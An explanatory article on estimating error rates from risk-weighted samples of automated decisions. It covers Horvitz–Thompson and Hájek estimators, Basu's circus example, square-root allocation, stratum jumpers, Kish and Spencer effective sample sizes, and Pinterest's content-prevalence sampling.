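# Extreme weights and uniform mixing in risk-based audits of automated decisions

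## How does an audit that favours risky decisions estimate the overall error rate?

A risk-based audit is a review, usually by people, of a sample of an automated system's decisions, in which the decisions that look most likely to be wrong have the greatest chance of being selected. Organisations want the reviews to catch individual mistakes and to show how often the system is wrong across all its decisions, including the great majority that nobody reviews. The error rate in the sample can't simply be taken as the overall rate, because risky decisions are overrepresented. The method for estimating the overall rate comes from survey statistics and dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Tax authorities use versions of it to measure misreported tax, and video platforms use them to measure rule-breaking uploads.

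### Why organisations sample, and why they favour risky cases

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) assume that experts cannot feasibly check every decision an AI system makes at scale, and that only auditing a decision reveals whether it was wrong.

Regulators, meanwhile, ask for error figures. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the wording that Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, makes online services report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wants organisations that test AI decisions by human review to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error, according to the ICO's *Human review* guidance. US agencies have had a numerical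 standard to meet. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, cite federal guidelines of 2018 that asked for "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of ±3% or better at 95% confidence. (Later guidelines left agencies more discretion.)

The simplest design is uniform selection, which gives every decision the same chance of review. The share of errors in a uniform sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate without any correction. This design works less well when errors are rare. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes how Google measures the share of YouTube videos that break the site's rules. Keeping the relative error to 20% requires roughly 100 rule-breaking videos in the sample, but for the rarer kinds of violation, a uniform sample more often than not contained none.

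Organisations therefore use a risk score to direct reviewers towards likely errors. The score is a number, known for every decision before review, that should rise with the chance of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's daily measurement of policy-violating content. Over a year of production runs, adding risk scores to the selection rule raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with a rule based only on how often users had seen each item.

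Another reason to favour risky decisions has nothing to do with estimation. Reviewing a correct decision fixes nothing and may burden someone who did nothing wrong, a complaint that Henderson and colleagues record about random tax audits.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an organisation automates 1,000,000 decisions and can review 2,000 of them. A cutoff on its risk score splits the decisions into a high-risk group of 20,000 and a low-risk group of 980,000. The organisation knows the size of each group but not its error rate. It randomly selects 1,900 decisions from the high-risk group and 100 from the low-risk group for review.

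| | High-risk group | Low-risk group | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True error rate | 10% | 0.1% | 0.298% |
| True errors | 2,000 | 980 | 2,980 |
| Reviews | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors found, on average | 190 | 0.1 | 190.1 |

Favouring risky decisions works well for catching errors. A uniform audit of the same size would find about six, and it would need about 33,600 reviews to find the 100 that Liu mentions.

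The sample's error rate cannot serve as an estimate of the overall rate. About 190 errors in 2,000 reviews is 9.5%, which is 32 times the true rate of 0.298%. The 9.5% is accurate for the sample, but 95% of the sampled cases are high-risk, compared with 2% of all decisions. Dividing the 190 errors by all 1,000,000 decisions gives 0.019%, about a sixteenth of the true rate, because it treats every unreviewed decision as correct.

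The example assumes, as Liu does, that reviewers always judge correctly. Even rare mistakes by reviewers matter. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one decision in a thousand is wrong, and reviewers mark one in a thousand correct decisions as wrong, about half of all recorded errors are false.

### Weights

The correction starts from each decision's inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed before selection, that it enters the sample. In the example, this is 1,900 / 20,000, or 9.5%, for a high-risk decision and 100 / 980,000, or about 0.01%, for a low-risk one.

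The weight of a reviewed decision is one divided by its inclusion probability. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* describes it as the average number of units in the population that each sampled unit represents. Here, a reviewed high-risk decision has a weight of about 10.5, so it represents itself and nine or ten others. A reviewed low-risk decision has a weight of 9,800.

The audit estimates the number of errors by adding up the weights of the reviewed decisions found wrong. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Dividing this estimate by the total number of decisions gives the estimated error rate. On average, the high-risk reviews contribute 190 × 10.526 = 2,000 errors to the estimate and the low-risk reviews contribute 0.1 × 9,800 = 980, which add up to 2,980, the true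 number of errors.

The 100 low-risk reviews find a tenth of an error only on average. Usually they find none and add nothing to the estimated total, but when they find one error, it adds 9,800, more than three times the true total.

### Why the weighted estimate is right on average

Number the decisions from 1 to $N$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if decision $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if the draw picks it and 0 if not. The true number of errors is $T = \sum_i y_i$. Then the weighted estimate and its average over all possible draws are

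$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \, y_i}{\pi_i},$$

$$E[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E[\delta_i] \, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i \, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = T.$$

Only $\delta_i$ is random here. Whether a decision is wrong is fixed, and the average of $\delta_i$ over repeated draws is by definition $\pi_i$, which cancels the $\pi_i$ in the denominator. For example, a wrong decision with a 1 in 9,800 chance of review enters the sample once in 9,800 draws on average and counts for 9,800 when it does, so its average contribution is one. The estimate is unbiased in the sense that its average over many hypothetical audits equals the true error rate, but the estimate from any single audit may be far from that rate.

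The risk score affects the estimate only through $\pi_i$, so a bad score can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it. Two experiments support this.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits on multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They grouped the language model GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence it reported and drew random samples within each group, repeating the simulation 5,000 times. Although self-reported confidence is often a poor guide to the chance of being right, the estimates averaged close to the model's true accuracy of 80.54% at every budget they tried.

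Dobi and colleagues deliberately damaged the score in a synthetic population where violations were rare. As the score became worse at separating violating items from harmless ones, the estimate's bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 27% when the damage was moderate and by 63% when it was severe.

### What goes wrong when a chance is zero or unknown

The algebra works only if every inclusion probability is above zero. If the organisation in the example draws all 2,000 reviews at random from the high-risk group, or reviews the 2,000 decisions with the highest scores, low-risk decisions have no chance of review. With the random draw, each review has a weight of 10, the reviewers find about 200 errors, and the weighted estimate is about 2,000. That estimate omits the 980 low-risk errors, a third of the total, and repeating the audit would omit them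 every time.

No formula can recover the number of low-risk errors from an audit that never reviews low-risk decisions. A second organisation could be identical except that its low-risk group contains 98,000 errors instead of 980. Its reviewers would see the same cases and reach the same verdicts, so any formula applied to those verdicts would give both organisations the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

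Choi and colleagues put bounds on this kind of ignorance by letting the accuracy of the unaudited cases be anything from 0% to 100%. In the example, finding 200 errors and leaving 998,000 decisions unreviewed is compatible with any total from 200 to 998,200 errors. The original audit, with its 100 low-risk reviews, leaves a range just as wide, because these bounds use only the verdicts and ignore how the cases were selected. But those 100 cases were drawn at random from the low-risk group, which allows auditors to estimate how far their estimate is likely to be from the truth.

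An organisation can try to estimate the overall error rate by using a model to predict errors among the decisions it never reviews. Henderson and colleagues tested this on US tax audit data. When they always selected the returns with the highest predicted misreporting and used the fitted model to estimate the average across all returns, the estimate was substantially biased. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They still judged the approach unacceptable for many public policy uses, because nothing guarantees that the remaining bias is small.

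Practical systems are designed so that every item has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues add a small positive constant to the score term that sets this chance, and give items without a score a typical one, such as the day's median. Gibbs and colleagues audit every decision in a stream whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and give all the others a small, fixed "spot-check" probability. If that probability is 1%, an error found by spot check counts 100 times when the system adjusts its threshold. Because the threshold moves as results come in, a decision's chance of audit depends on earlier audits. The weighting remains valid as long as the system sets each chance before it draws. Mixing some uniform selection into the risk-based selection also keeps every chance above zero.

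The probabilities must also be known, and an unfinished review can make them unknown even when the sample was drawn correctly. Liu gives the case of reviewers who start with the highest-scoring videos to get harmful ones off the site quickly. If someone computes the error rate before the queue is empty, most of the missing verdicts are for low-scoring videos. Those videos were less likely to contribute a verdict than the plan assumed, so weights taken from the plan are wrong. Liu's remedy is to estimate the violation rate within each band of scores from the videos that have a verdict, then combine these rates, weighting each band by its true size. This works if, within a band, violating videos are no more likely than harmless ones to be missing a verdict. It would fail if violations took longer to confirm.

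### The ratio estimate

A second version of the estimate divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of the number of decisions:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i \, y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i \delta_i / \pi_i}.$$

This ratio estimate, also called the Hájek estimator, is the weighted share of errors in the sample. Its denominator estimates $N$, the total number of decisions, so it works even when that number is unknown. Datta and Polson (2026) point out in *Inverse Probability Weighting* that the estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages.

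In the worked example, the weighted and ratio estimates are equal because the organisation fixes the number of reviews in each group, so the sampled weights always add up to 20,000 + 980,000 = 1,000,000. The estimates can differ if the organisation decides on each case by a separate random draw, with the same inclusion probabilities, because the number of low-risk reviews then varies around 100. With 110 low-risk reviews and 1,900 high-risk reviews, the weights add up to 1,098,000, and the ratio estimate of the error rate is about 9% lower than the weighted estimate.

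Datta and Polson, following a standard textbook, list conditions under which the ratio estimate varies less from sample to sample. One is that every unit has the same chance of selection and the sample size varies by chance. Another is that large values tend to go with small inclusion probabilities. In an audit, that would mean errors were concentrated among the decisions scored as safe, so the risk score would be ranking decisions in the wrong direction. When the score works and errors are as rare as in the example, the two estimates perform about equally well.

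## Why can one error among rarely checked decisions swing the estimate?

Each of the 100 low-risk reviews in the example has a 0.1% chance of finding an error, so the chance that none of them finds one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. In that case, only the high-risk reviews contribute to the estimate, which is near 2,000 errors. If the reviewers find one low-risk error, its weight of 9,800 raises the estimate to about 11,800.

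| Low-risk errors found | Share of audits | Typical estimate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 11,800 | 1.18% |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 21,600 or more | 2.16% or more |

The true total, 2,980, falls in the gap between the first two rows. Random variation in the high-risk reviews is too small to bridge that gap, because their contribution has a standard deviation of only about 130 errors. So almost every audit gives an estimate far from the true total, even though the average over many audits is right.

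Suppose the organisation repeats the audit every month. It would typically report an error rate of about 0.2% for most of a year, then 1.2% for a month, then 0.2% again, with no change in the system. The audit is also bad at noticing real changes. If the low-risk error rate doubled, the true total would rise to 3,960, but 82% of audits would still find no low-risk error and report about 2,000. (The usual confidence interval, computed from the same reviews, is misleadingly narrow in those audits.)

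The risk-based audit's estimate has a standard deviation of about 3,100 errors, which is more than the true total. With 2,000 uniformly selected reviews, the standard deviation is about 1,220. The risk-based audit catches far more errors than the uniform one, but its estimate of the total is about two and a half times as uncertain.

### Basu's elephants

The best-known illustration of this problem is a joke about a circus, from *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971). The circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer thinks he still does, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is not unbiased. They compromise by choosing the elephant at random, with a 99% chance of choosing Sambo and the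 remaining 1% split equally among the other 49.

The draw picks Sambo, whose chance of selection was 0.99. The statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which divides Sambo's weight by that chance and so puts the whole herd's weight at barely more than one elephant's. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant. Jumbo's chance was 1 in 4,900, so the estimate would have been 4,900 times his weight.

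If all the elephants weighed the same, the estimate would be about a fiftieth of the true total 99% of the time and 98 times the true total 1% of the time. These outcomes average to the true total, so the estimate is unbiased, but as Alan Welsh notes in his commentary, *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), it is far from the true weight in every possible sample. The audit in the worked example has a milder form of the same problem.

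DasGupta (2011), in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*, reprints the replies other statisticians made at the time. J. C. Koop blamed the selection probabilities. Since the owner had a list of past weights, Koop argued, the statistician should have made each elephant's chance of selection proportional to its past weight. If the elephants had all grown by the same percentage, the estimate would then have been exactly right whichever elephant was selected. Basu asked what Koop would do on learning that Jumbo had been on hunger strike for ten days. Jumbo's past weight would then be a bad guide to its present weight, but Koop's plan would still give Jumbo the greatest chance of selection.

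Jaroslav Hájek kept the probabilities and changed the estimator. Let $A_i$ be an elephant's past weight, $Y_i$ its present weight and $A$ the past weight of the whole herd, and let $\delta_i$ again be 1 for a selected elephant and 0 for the rest. Hájek's estimate of the total is

$$A \times \frac{\sum_i \delta_i \, Y_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i \delta_i \, A_i / \pi_i}.$$

With one elephant in the sample, $\pi_i$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Sampling Sambo would give an estimate of roughly 50 times his weight, as the owner wanted, and sampling Jumbo would also give a sensible figure. Basu saw no merit in this, because a surveyor who trusts the past weights could ignore the selection probabilities and use the plain ratio of present to past weight.

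Hájek's repair does little for the audit. Here, a decision's predicted chance of error takes the place of an elephant's past weight. If that prediction is the same for every decision in a group, Hájek's formula gives the ordinary weighted estimate, just as the ratio estimate does when the number of reviews in each group is fixed. A low-risk error then still adds 9,800. Although an elephant's past weight nearly determines its present weight, a risk score can't be used to identify the one wrong decision among a thousand that look safe. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) explains that, in general, dividing by the sampled weights reduces the effect of extreme ones and usually, but not always, lowers the variance.

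Basu took the example as a reason to distrust unequal selection probabilities altogether. Most survey statisticians keep them but do not insist on unbiasedness, because it often makes the mean squared error much larger than necessary, as Rao (2011) explains in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*. Koop's reply suggests another remedy, choosing better probabilities before the draw.

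### Which term blows up

The formula for the variance is simplest if the organisation decides on each case by a separate random draw. The selection indicator $\delta_i$ then has variance $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. Dividing the indicator by $\pi_i$ divides its variance by $\pi_i^2$. Adding up over all decisions gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{T}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right).$$

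Each wrong decision contributes its weight minus one, whether or not the audit selects it. Correct decisions contribute nothing, however large their weights.

In the example, the 2,000 high-risk errors contribute about 9.5 each, or 19,000 in total. The 980 low-risk errors contribute 9,799 each, or 9.6 million, which is 99.8% of the variance. The square root of the sum is about 3,100. (Fixing the number of reviews in each group, as the example does, hardly changes this.)

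The term $1/\pi_i$ grows without limit as the chance of reviewing a decision approaches zero. Halving the chance of reviewing a wrong decision roughly doubles its contribution. Datta and Polson point out that a standard guarantee on the variance depends on every inclusion probability staying above some fixed minimum.

A predictive model can help, but it doesn't remove the term. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, study a method that starts from a model's predictions for all cases and corrects those predictions using the reviewed cases. In their variance formula, the same factor, $1/\pi_i - 1$, multiplies the squared prediction error, so the variance becomes large when the model is badly wrong about a case that had little chance of review.

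### The square-root rule

An organisation that already knew which decisions were wrong could draw only from those and get the total exactly right, as Liu notes, but it would have no need to sample. In practice it has the risk score. Let $e_i$ be the error rate among decisions with the same score as decision $i$. Replacing the unknown $y_i$ with $e_i$ gives the expected variance, and the part that depends on the selection rule is

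$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i = n,$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews. Raising $\pi_i$ slightly reduces the sum at a rate of $e_i/\pi_i^2$. If this rate were higher for one decision than for another, moving some probability to it would lower the variance. At the minimum the rate must therefore be equal for all decisions, which means that

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{e_i}.$$

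Liu derives this rule for YouTube's sampling. Li and colleagues give a more general version, in which the selection probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error. If the prediction is always zero, this becomes the square root of the expected square of the quantity itself. An error indicator is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the selection probability is proportional to the square root of the probability of error. When an elephant's weight is almost known, the square root of its expected square is close to the weight itself, which gives Koop's advice to select in proportion to weight.

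Making the selection probabilities proportional to the error rate has no advantage over uniform selection. With uniform selection, $\pi_i = n/N$ and the sum is $N\sum e_i/n$. With proportional selection, a decision ten times as likely to be wrong is ten times as likely to be reviewed. Every term then equals $\sum e_i/n$, and there are $N$ of them, so the sum is the same. Proportional selection reduces the terms for high-risk decisions but increases the terms for low-risk ones by the same total amount.

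In the example, the organisation fixes the number of reviews in each group, so chance affects only how many of those reviews find an error. A decision's chance of review should therefore be proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is its group's error rate. Jerzy Neyman introduced this allocation in 1934, and according to Rao, his work freed survey sampling from the assumption that everyone should have an equal chance of selection. The square root is 0.3 for the high-risk group and 0.0316 for the low-risk group, so a high-risk decision should be about 9.5 times as likely to be reviewed as a low-risk one, compared with about 930 times in the original audit.

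Multiplying by the group sizes gives 20,000 × 0.3 = 6,000 and 980,000 × 0.0316 ≈ 31,000. Dividing 2,000 reviews in that proportion gives about 325 high-risk and 1,675 low-risk reviews.

| Selection | High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Weight of a low-risk decision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 1,900 | 100 | 9,800 | 3,100 |
| Proportional to error rate | 1,342 | 658 | 1,490 | 1,220 |
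| Uniform | about 40 | about 1,960 | 500 | 1,220 |
| Square-root rule | 325 | 1,675 | 585 | 825 |

Most of the reviews go to the low-risk group because it is 49 times as large. The standard deviation is about a third lower than under uniform selection, but reviewers catch only about 34 errors, compared with 190 in the original audit.

By the same arithmetic, the original split would be the best one only if the low-risk group had about a tenth of an error among its 980,000 decisions. For the original audit just to match uniform selection, the group could contain no more than about 105 errors, but it contains 980. Sending 95% of the reviews to the high-risk group makes sense for estimation only if the organisation can be extremely confident in its score.

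### How a score comes to miss errors

The square-root rule needs the error rate at each score. If the score is itself a probability, the organisation could use it as the error rate. Liu warns that this often fails, because developers who train a classifier on rare events commonly add positive cases or remove negative ones. The resulting probabilities fit the altered training data. If the alteration multiplied the odds of error by 100, for example, true rates of 10% and 0.1% would appear as about 92% and 9%. Under the square-root rule, the high-risk decisions would then be about 3 times as likely to be reviewed as the low-risk ones, instead of 10 times. This mistake wastes some reviews but isn't the dangerous kind, because it makes the weights more even.

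Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the model puts the low-risk error rate at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. The rule would assign only about 270 reviews to the low-risk group, and the standard deviation would be about 1,900, worse than under uniform selection. Li and colleagues note that large language models are often overconfident in their answers. They also tested the effect of poor uncertainty estimates on real data, using a Pew survey to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. They deliberately trained the predictive model on a small dataset so that it would estimate its own uncertainty poorly, then used those uncertainty estimates to decide whose answers to collect. Over 500 trials, the approval estimates were less precise than with uniform selection because some of the selection probabilities were extreme. Estimates also lost precision in Pinterest's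 simulations with a damaged score.

An accurate score can become inaccurate over time. The cases may change, as when a lender enters a new market, and Li and colleagues list such shifts as another source of bad uncertainty scores. People may also adapt to the score. In Liu's example, uploaders learn which violating videos the classifiers miss and post more of them. Violations then move into the low-scoring group, where each one has a large weight. Liu suggests estimating the error rates from recent data only, or giving older data less influence, but this leaves fewer reviews at each score, and low scores had few errors to begin with.

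This scarcity can lead an organisation to stop reviewing low-risk decisions. A simple way to estimate error rates is to sort past reviews into bands by score and use the share of errors in each band. If the past reviews in a band contain no errors, its estimated rate is zero, and Liu points out that the sampling rule would then draw nothing from it. In the example, an organisation that planned its next audit from the results of the last one would have a 90% chance of assigning no reviews to the low-risk group. It would then never find the errors that could correct the estimate. If the last audit had instead found one error in its 100 low-risk reviews, the estimated rate would be 1%, ten times too high, and the next audit would assign about 1,880 of its 2,000 reviews to that group.

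Liu mentions two ways around this. One is to redraw the bands so that each contains at least one error. The other is to fit a curve to the error rates across all scores and use it to estimate the rate at low ones. The curve keeps the low-risk rate above zero, but that estimate depends heavily on the kind of curve the analyst chose, since the data come mostly from high scores.

### Stratum jumpers

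Business surveys have long had this problem. A statistical agency typically sorts firms into groups, or strata, by size, region and industry, then surveys all the largest firms and a small fraction of the rest. The register it uses to sort them may be out of date, so a firm listed as small may have become large. Statisticians call such a firm a stratum jumper. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, in an article published by Statistics Canada, say it is not unusual for 5% to 10% of units to be stratum jumpers. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of domain means from business surveys*, add that jumpers can produce extreme variation in the weights and skewed estimates, especially for parts of the population with few observations.

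An audit has stratum jumpers when it computes the risk score from wrong or stale records. Suppose such records put 1,000 of the example's high-risk decisions (5%) in the low-risk group, and a tenth of those 1,000 are wrong. Those 100 misplaced errors would add more than 50 times as much to the variance as the 1,900 errors that remained in the high-risk group.

Large weights can cause more trouble in business surveys than in audits that count errors, because a misplaced firm can also have very large sales, whereas every error counts as one before weighting. An audit that measures the money lost through wrong decisions would have the same problem as business surveys.

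Correct records do not fully solve the problem, because the variables used for sorting may have little to do with the quantity being estimated. Favre Martinoz and colleagues give the example of a Canadian survey of irrigation water use, which depends partly on the year's weather. They conclude that careful design can seldom remove influential cases completely. Similarly, a risk score built to predict one kind of error may be a poor predictor of another.

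An organisation can still limit the influence of such errors by reviewing a minimum fraction of every group. Bocci (2006) describes a survey of employers that used Neyman's allocation but added a minimum sampling fraction, partly to reduce the effect of stratum jumpers. If an organisation reviews at least one decision in 1,000 in every group, no error can have a weight above 1,000, no matter how wrong its risk score was.

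## How much information is left, and when does Kish's formula mislead?

An audit of 2,000 cases with very uneven weights can be less precise than a much smaller uniform audit. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. It uses only the weights, so an organisation can calculate it before reviewing any cases. But it therefore ignores where the errors are, and in a risk-based audit it can be wrong by a large factor.

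### Kish's formula

The derivation, which von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, sets out, starts from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose a sample has $n$ cases with outcomes $y_i$ and fixed weights $w_i$. If the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

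A plain average of $m$ cases has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives Kish's effective sample size:

$$n_K = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the worked example, the 2,000 sampled weights add up to 1,000,000. Their squares add up to about 9.604 billion, nearly all of it from the 100 low-risk reviews. The Kish size is therefore about 104. Because the low-risk reviews account for 98% of the total weight, the Kish size is close to what it would be without the 1,900 high-risk reviews.

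Statisticians often quote the same information as a design effect, the factor by which a design multiplies the variance compared with a uniform sample of the same size. Kish's version is

$$\frac{n}{n_K} = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2,$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their average. The sampled weights in the example average 500 and have a standard deviation of about 2,130. The squared CV is 18.2, the design effect is 19.2, and 2,000 / 19.2 is again 104.

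Kish's design effect is one plus a square, so it is never below one, and the Kish size never exceeds the real sample size. The formula therefore can never show a gain in precision from unequal selection. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, regard this as a serious defect because well-chosen unequal selection can be more precise than uniform selection.

### What the formula assumes

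Kish's formula assumes that every outcome has the same variance, whatever its weight, and this assumption fails in a risk-based audit. The variance of an error indicator is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate. It is 0.09 in the high-risk group and about 0.001 in the low-risk group, a ninetyfold difference. An organisation that uses a good risk score creates this difference on purpose.

The variance-based effective sample size avoids the assumption. It is the number of uniformly selected reviews that would give the same variance for the quantity that the audit estimates. If $\bar{y}$ is the overall error rate, then

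$$n_V = \frac{N^2\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{T})}.$$

For the original audit, this is 2.97 billion divided by 9.61 million, or about 309. The table compares the two measures for the designs from the previous section, including the square-root rule that minimises the variance.

| Selection | High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Kish size | Variance-based size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
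| Original audit | 1,900 | 100 | 104 | 309 |
| Proportional to error rate | 1,342 | 658 | 685 | 2,000 |
| Uniform | about 40 | about 1,960 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Square-root rule | 325 | 1,675 | 1,740 | 4,350 |

Kish's formula ranks the square-root rule below uniform selection, although a sample drawn by that rule is as informative as a uniform sample more than twice its size. The formula also implies that proportional selection loses two thirds of the sample, although that method loses nothing. It correctly rates the original audit as poor but overstates how poor. Almost all of that audit's uncertainty comes from its 100 low-risk reviews. Low-risk decisions have about a third of the variance of decisions drawn uniformly from the whole million, so the 100 reviews are worth about 300 uniform ones.

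A sample's effective size depends on what is being estimated. If the score did not predict errors, so that both groups had the same error rate, the variance-based size would equal the Kish size. The Kish size is also correct for quantities unrelated to risk. If the organisation used the original audit to estimate the share of decisions about customers over 65, and age were unrelated to the score, its 2,000 reviews would have an effective size of only 104.

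Survey statisticians already know about these limits. Kish noted them in 1992, according to Henry and Valliant (2015) in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*. They explain that Kish derived the measure for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, and they advise caution where designers have deliberately related the weights to the outcome. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2025) give a similar warning in the documentation for *deffK*, a common software implementation. A related problem arises with weights that correct for missing responses, such as missing verdicts from an unfinished review queue. According to Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, weighting can lower the variance if the groups used for the correction predict the outcome, while Kish's formula still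 shows a loss.

Kish's formula can greatly understate the information in a weighted sample. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, simulates a software project whose ten tasks take random amounts of time and estimates the chance that it lasts more than 70 days. Only 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs lasted that long, so Owen made long tasks more likely and weighted the runs to correct for this, just as a risk-based audit oversamples likely errors. Stretching all ten tasks gave a Kish size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, with 43% of the weight on a single run, and no single stretching factor for all the tasks worked well. Owen then stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. The Kish size was just 7,470 from 200,000 runs, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary runs, so the sample was as informative as about 240 million of them.

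Kish's formula can also err in the other direction. Elvira and colleagues estimated the average of a bell-shaped distribution from weighted draws. When they drew from a distribution centred in the wrong place, the formula overstated the true effective size, and did so more as the centre moved further away. When the distribution they drew from was too wide, the formula sometimes understated the effective size. It is therefore unsafe to judge a sample as good or bad by its Kish size alone.

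### Spencer's correction

Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, adapted the design effect to outcomes that correlate with the selection probabilities. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a single draw picks case $i$. Spencer fits a straight line through the whole population,

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta q_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained. The approximate design effect is

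$$(1-\rho^2)(1+\mathrm{CV}^2) + \left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_y}\right)^2 \mathrm{CV}^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcome and selection probability and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If the outcome is exactly proportional to the selection probability, $\rho$ is one and $\alpha$ is zero, so the design effect is zero and every sample gives the right total. This is the case Koop had in mind for the elephants. If the two are unrelated and the average outcome is small compared with its standard deviation, as it is for rare errors, the result is close to Kish's.

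In the example, however, this approximation barely helps. The squared correlation is only 0.065, because 90% of even the high-risk decisions are correct. The design effect falls from 19.2 to 18.0, which raises the effective size from 104 to 111, but the true figure is 309. For the square-root rule, the approximation gives an effective size of about 1,850, still less than under uniform selection.

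The trouble lies in what the approximation leaves out. Spencer's full formula for the variance is

$$\alpha^2 N\left(\bar{W}-\frac{N}{n}\right) + (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2 N\bar{W} + N\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon^2,w) + 2\alpha N\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,w),$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average weight across the whole population. The short version assumes that the last two terms are negligible. The third term measures whether cases with large weights are more or less variable than the rest. In an audit of rare errors they are much less variable, because a group with few errors necessarily has a small $p(1-p)$. For the original audit the second term is about 26.7 million and the third is about minus 17.1 million. Together they give the correct variance of about 9.6 million, and the other two terms hardly matter.

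Henry and Valliant found the same pattern in a simulation. They built an artificial population of 50,000 tax returns from data on US tax-exempt organisations. They drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes, making an organisation's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its assets. For estimates of total liabilities, this design halved the variance compared with uniform selection, so 1,000 returns gave about the same precision as 2,000 selected uniformly. Kish's formula gave an equivalent of fewer than 800 returns, and Spencer's short version gave about 1,000. Spencer's full formula came within 3% of the true design effect.

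Henry and Valliant also extended the design effect to calibrated weights, which statisticians adjust after sampling so that weighted totals match known totals. Calibration can help a great deal when the outcome closely follows a variable whose total is known. The organisations' expenses closely followed their revenue, and calibrating to total revenue and assets reduced the design effect for expenses to 0.02. For a yes-or-no outcome, whether a person received Medicaid, the design effect after calibration was still about 0.9. Counting errors is more like the Medicaid case, because a risk score predicts individual errors poorly. An audit that estimates the money lost through wrong decisions could gain more from calibration.

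### Pinterest's production system and simulations

Pinterest shows Kish's effective sample size on the dashboards for its daily measurements of policy-violating content. Dobi and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the share of user views that went to violating items, so an item matters in proportion to its views. Each day the system draws items with probability proportional to

$$C_j\left(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon\right),$$

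where $C_j$ is the number of views, $s_j$ is the risk score and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score influences selection. At zero the score has no influence, and the draw amounts to a uniform sample of views. Production uses an exponent of one.

A large language model labels the sampled items, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed, and people recheck a random subsample. Typical budgets range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. Dobi and colleagues calculate that these budgets are large enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another, if errors on different days are independent.

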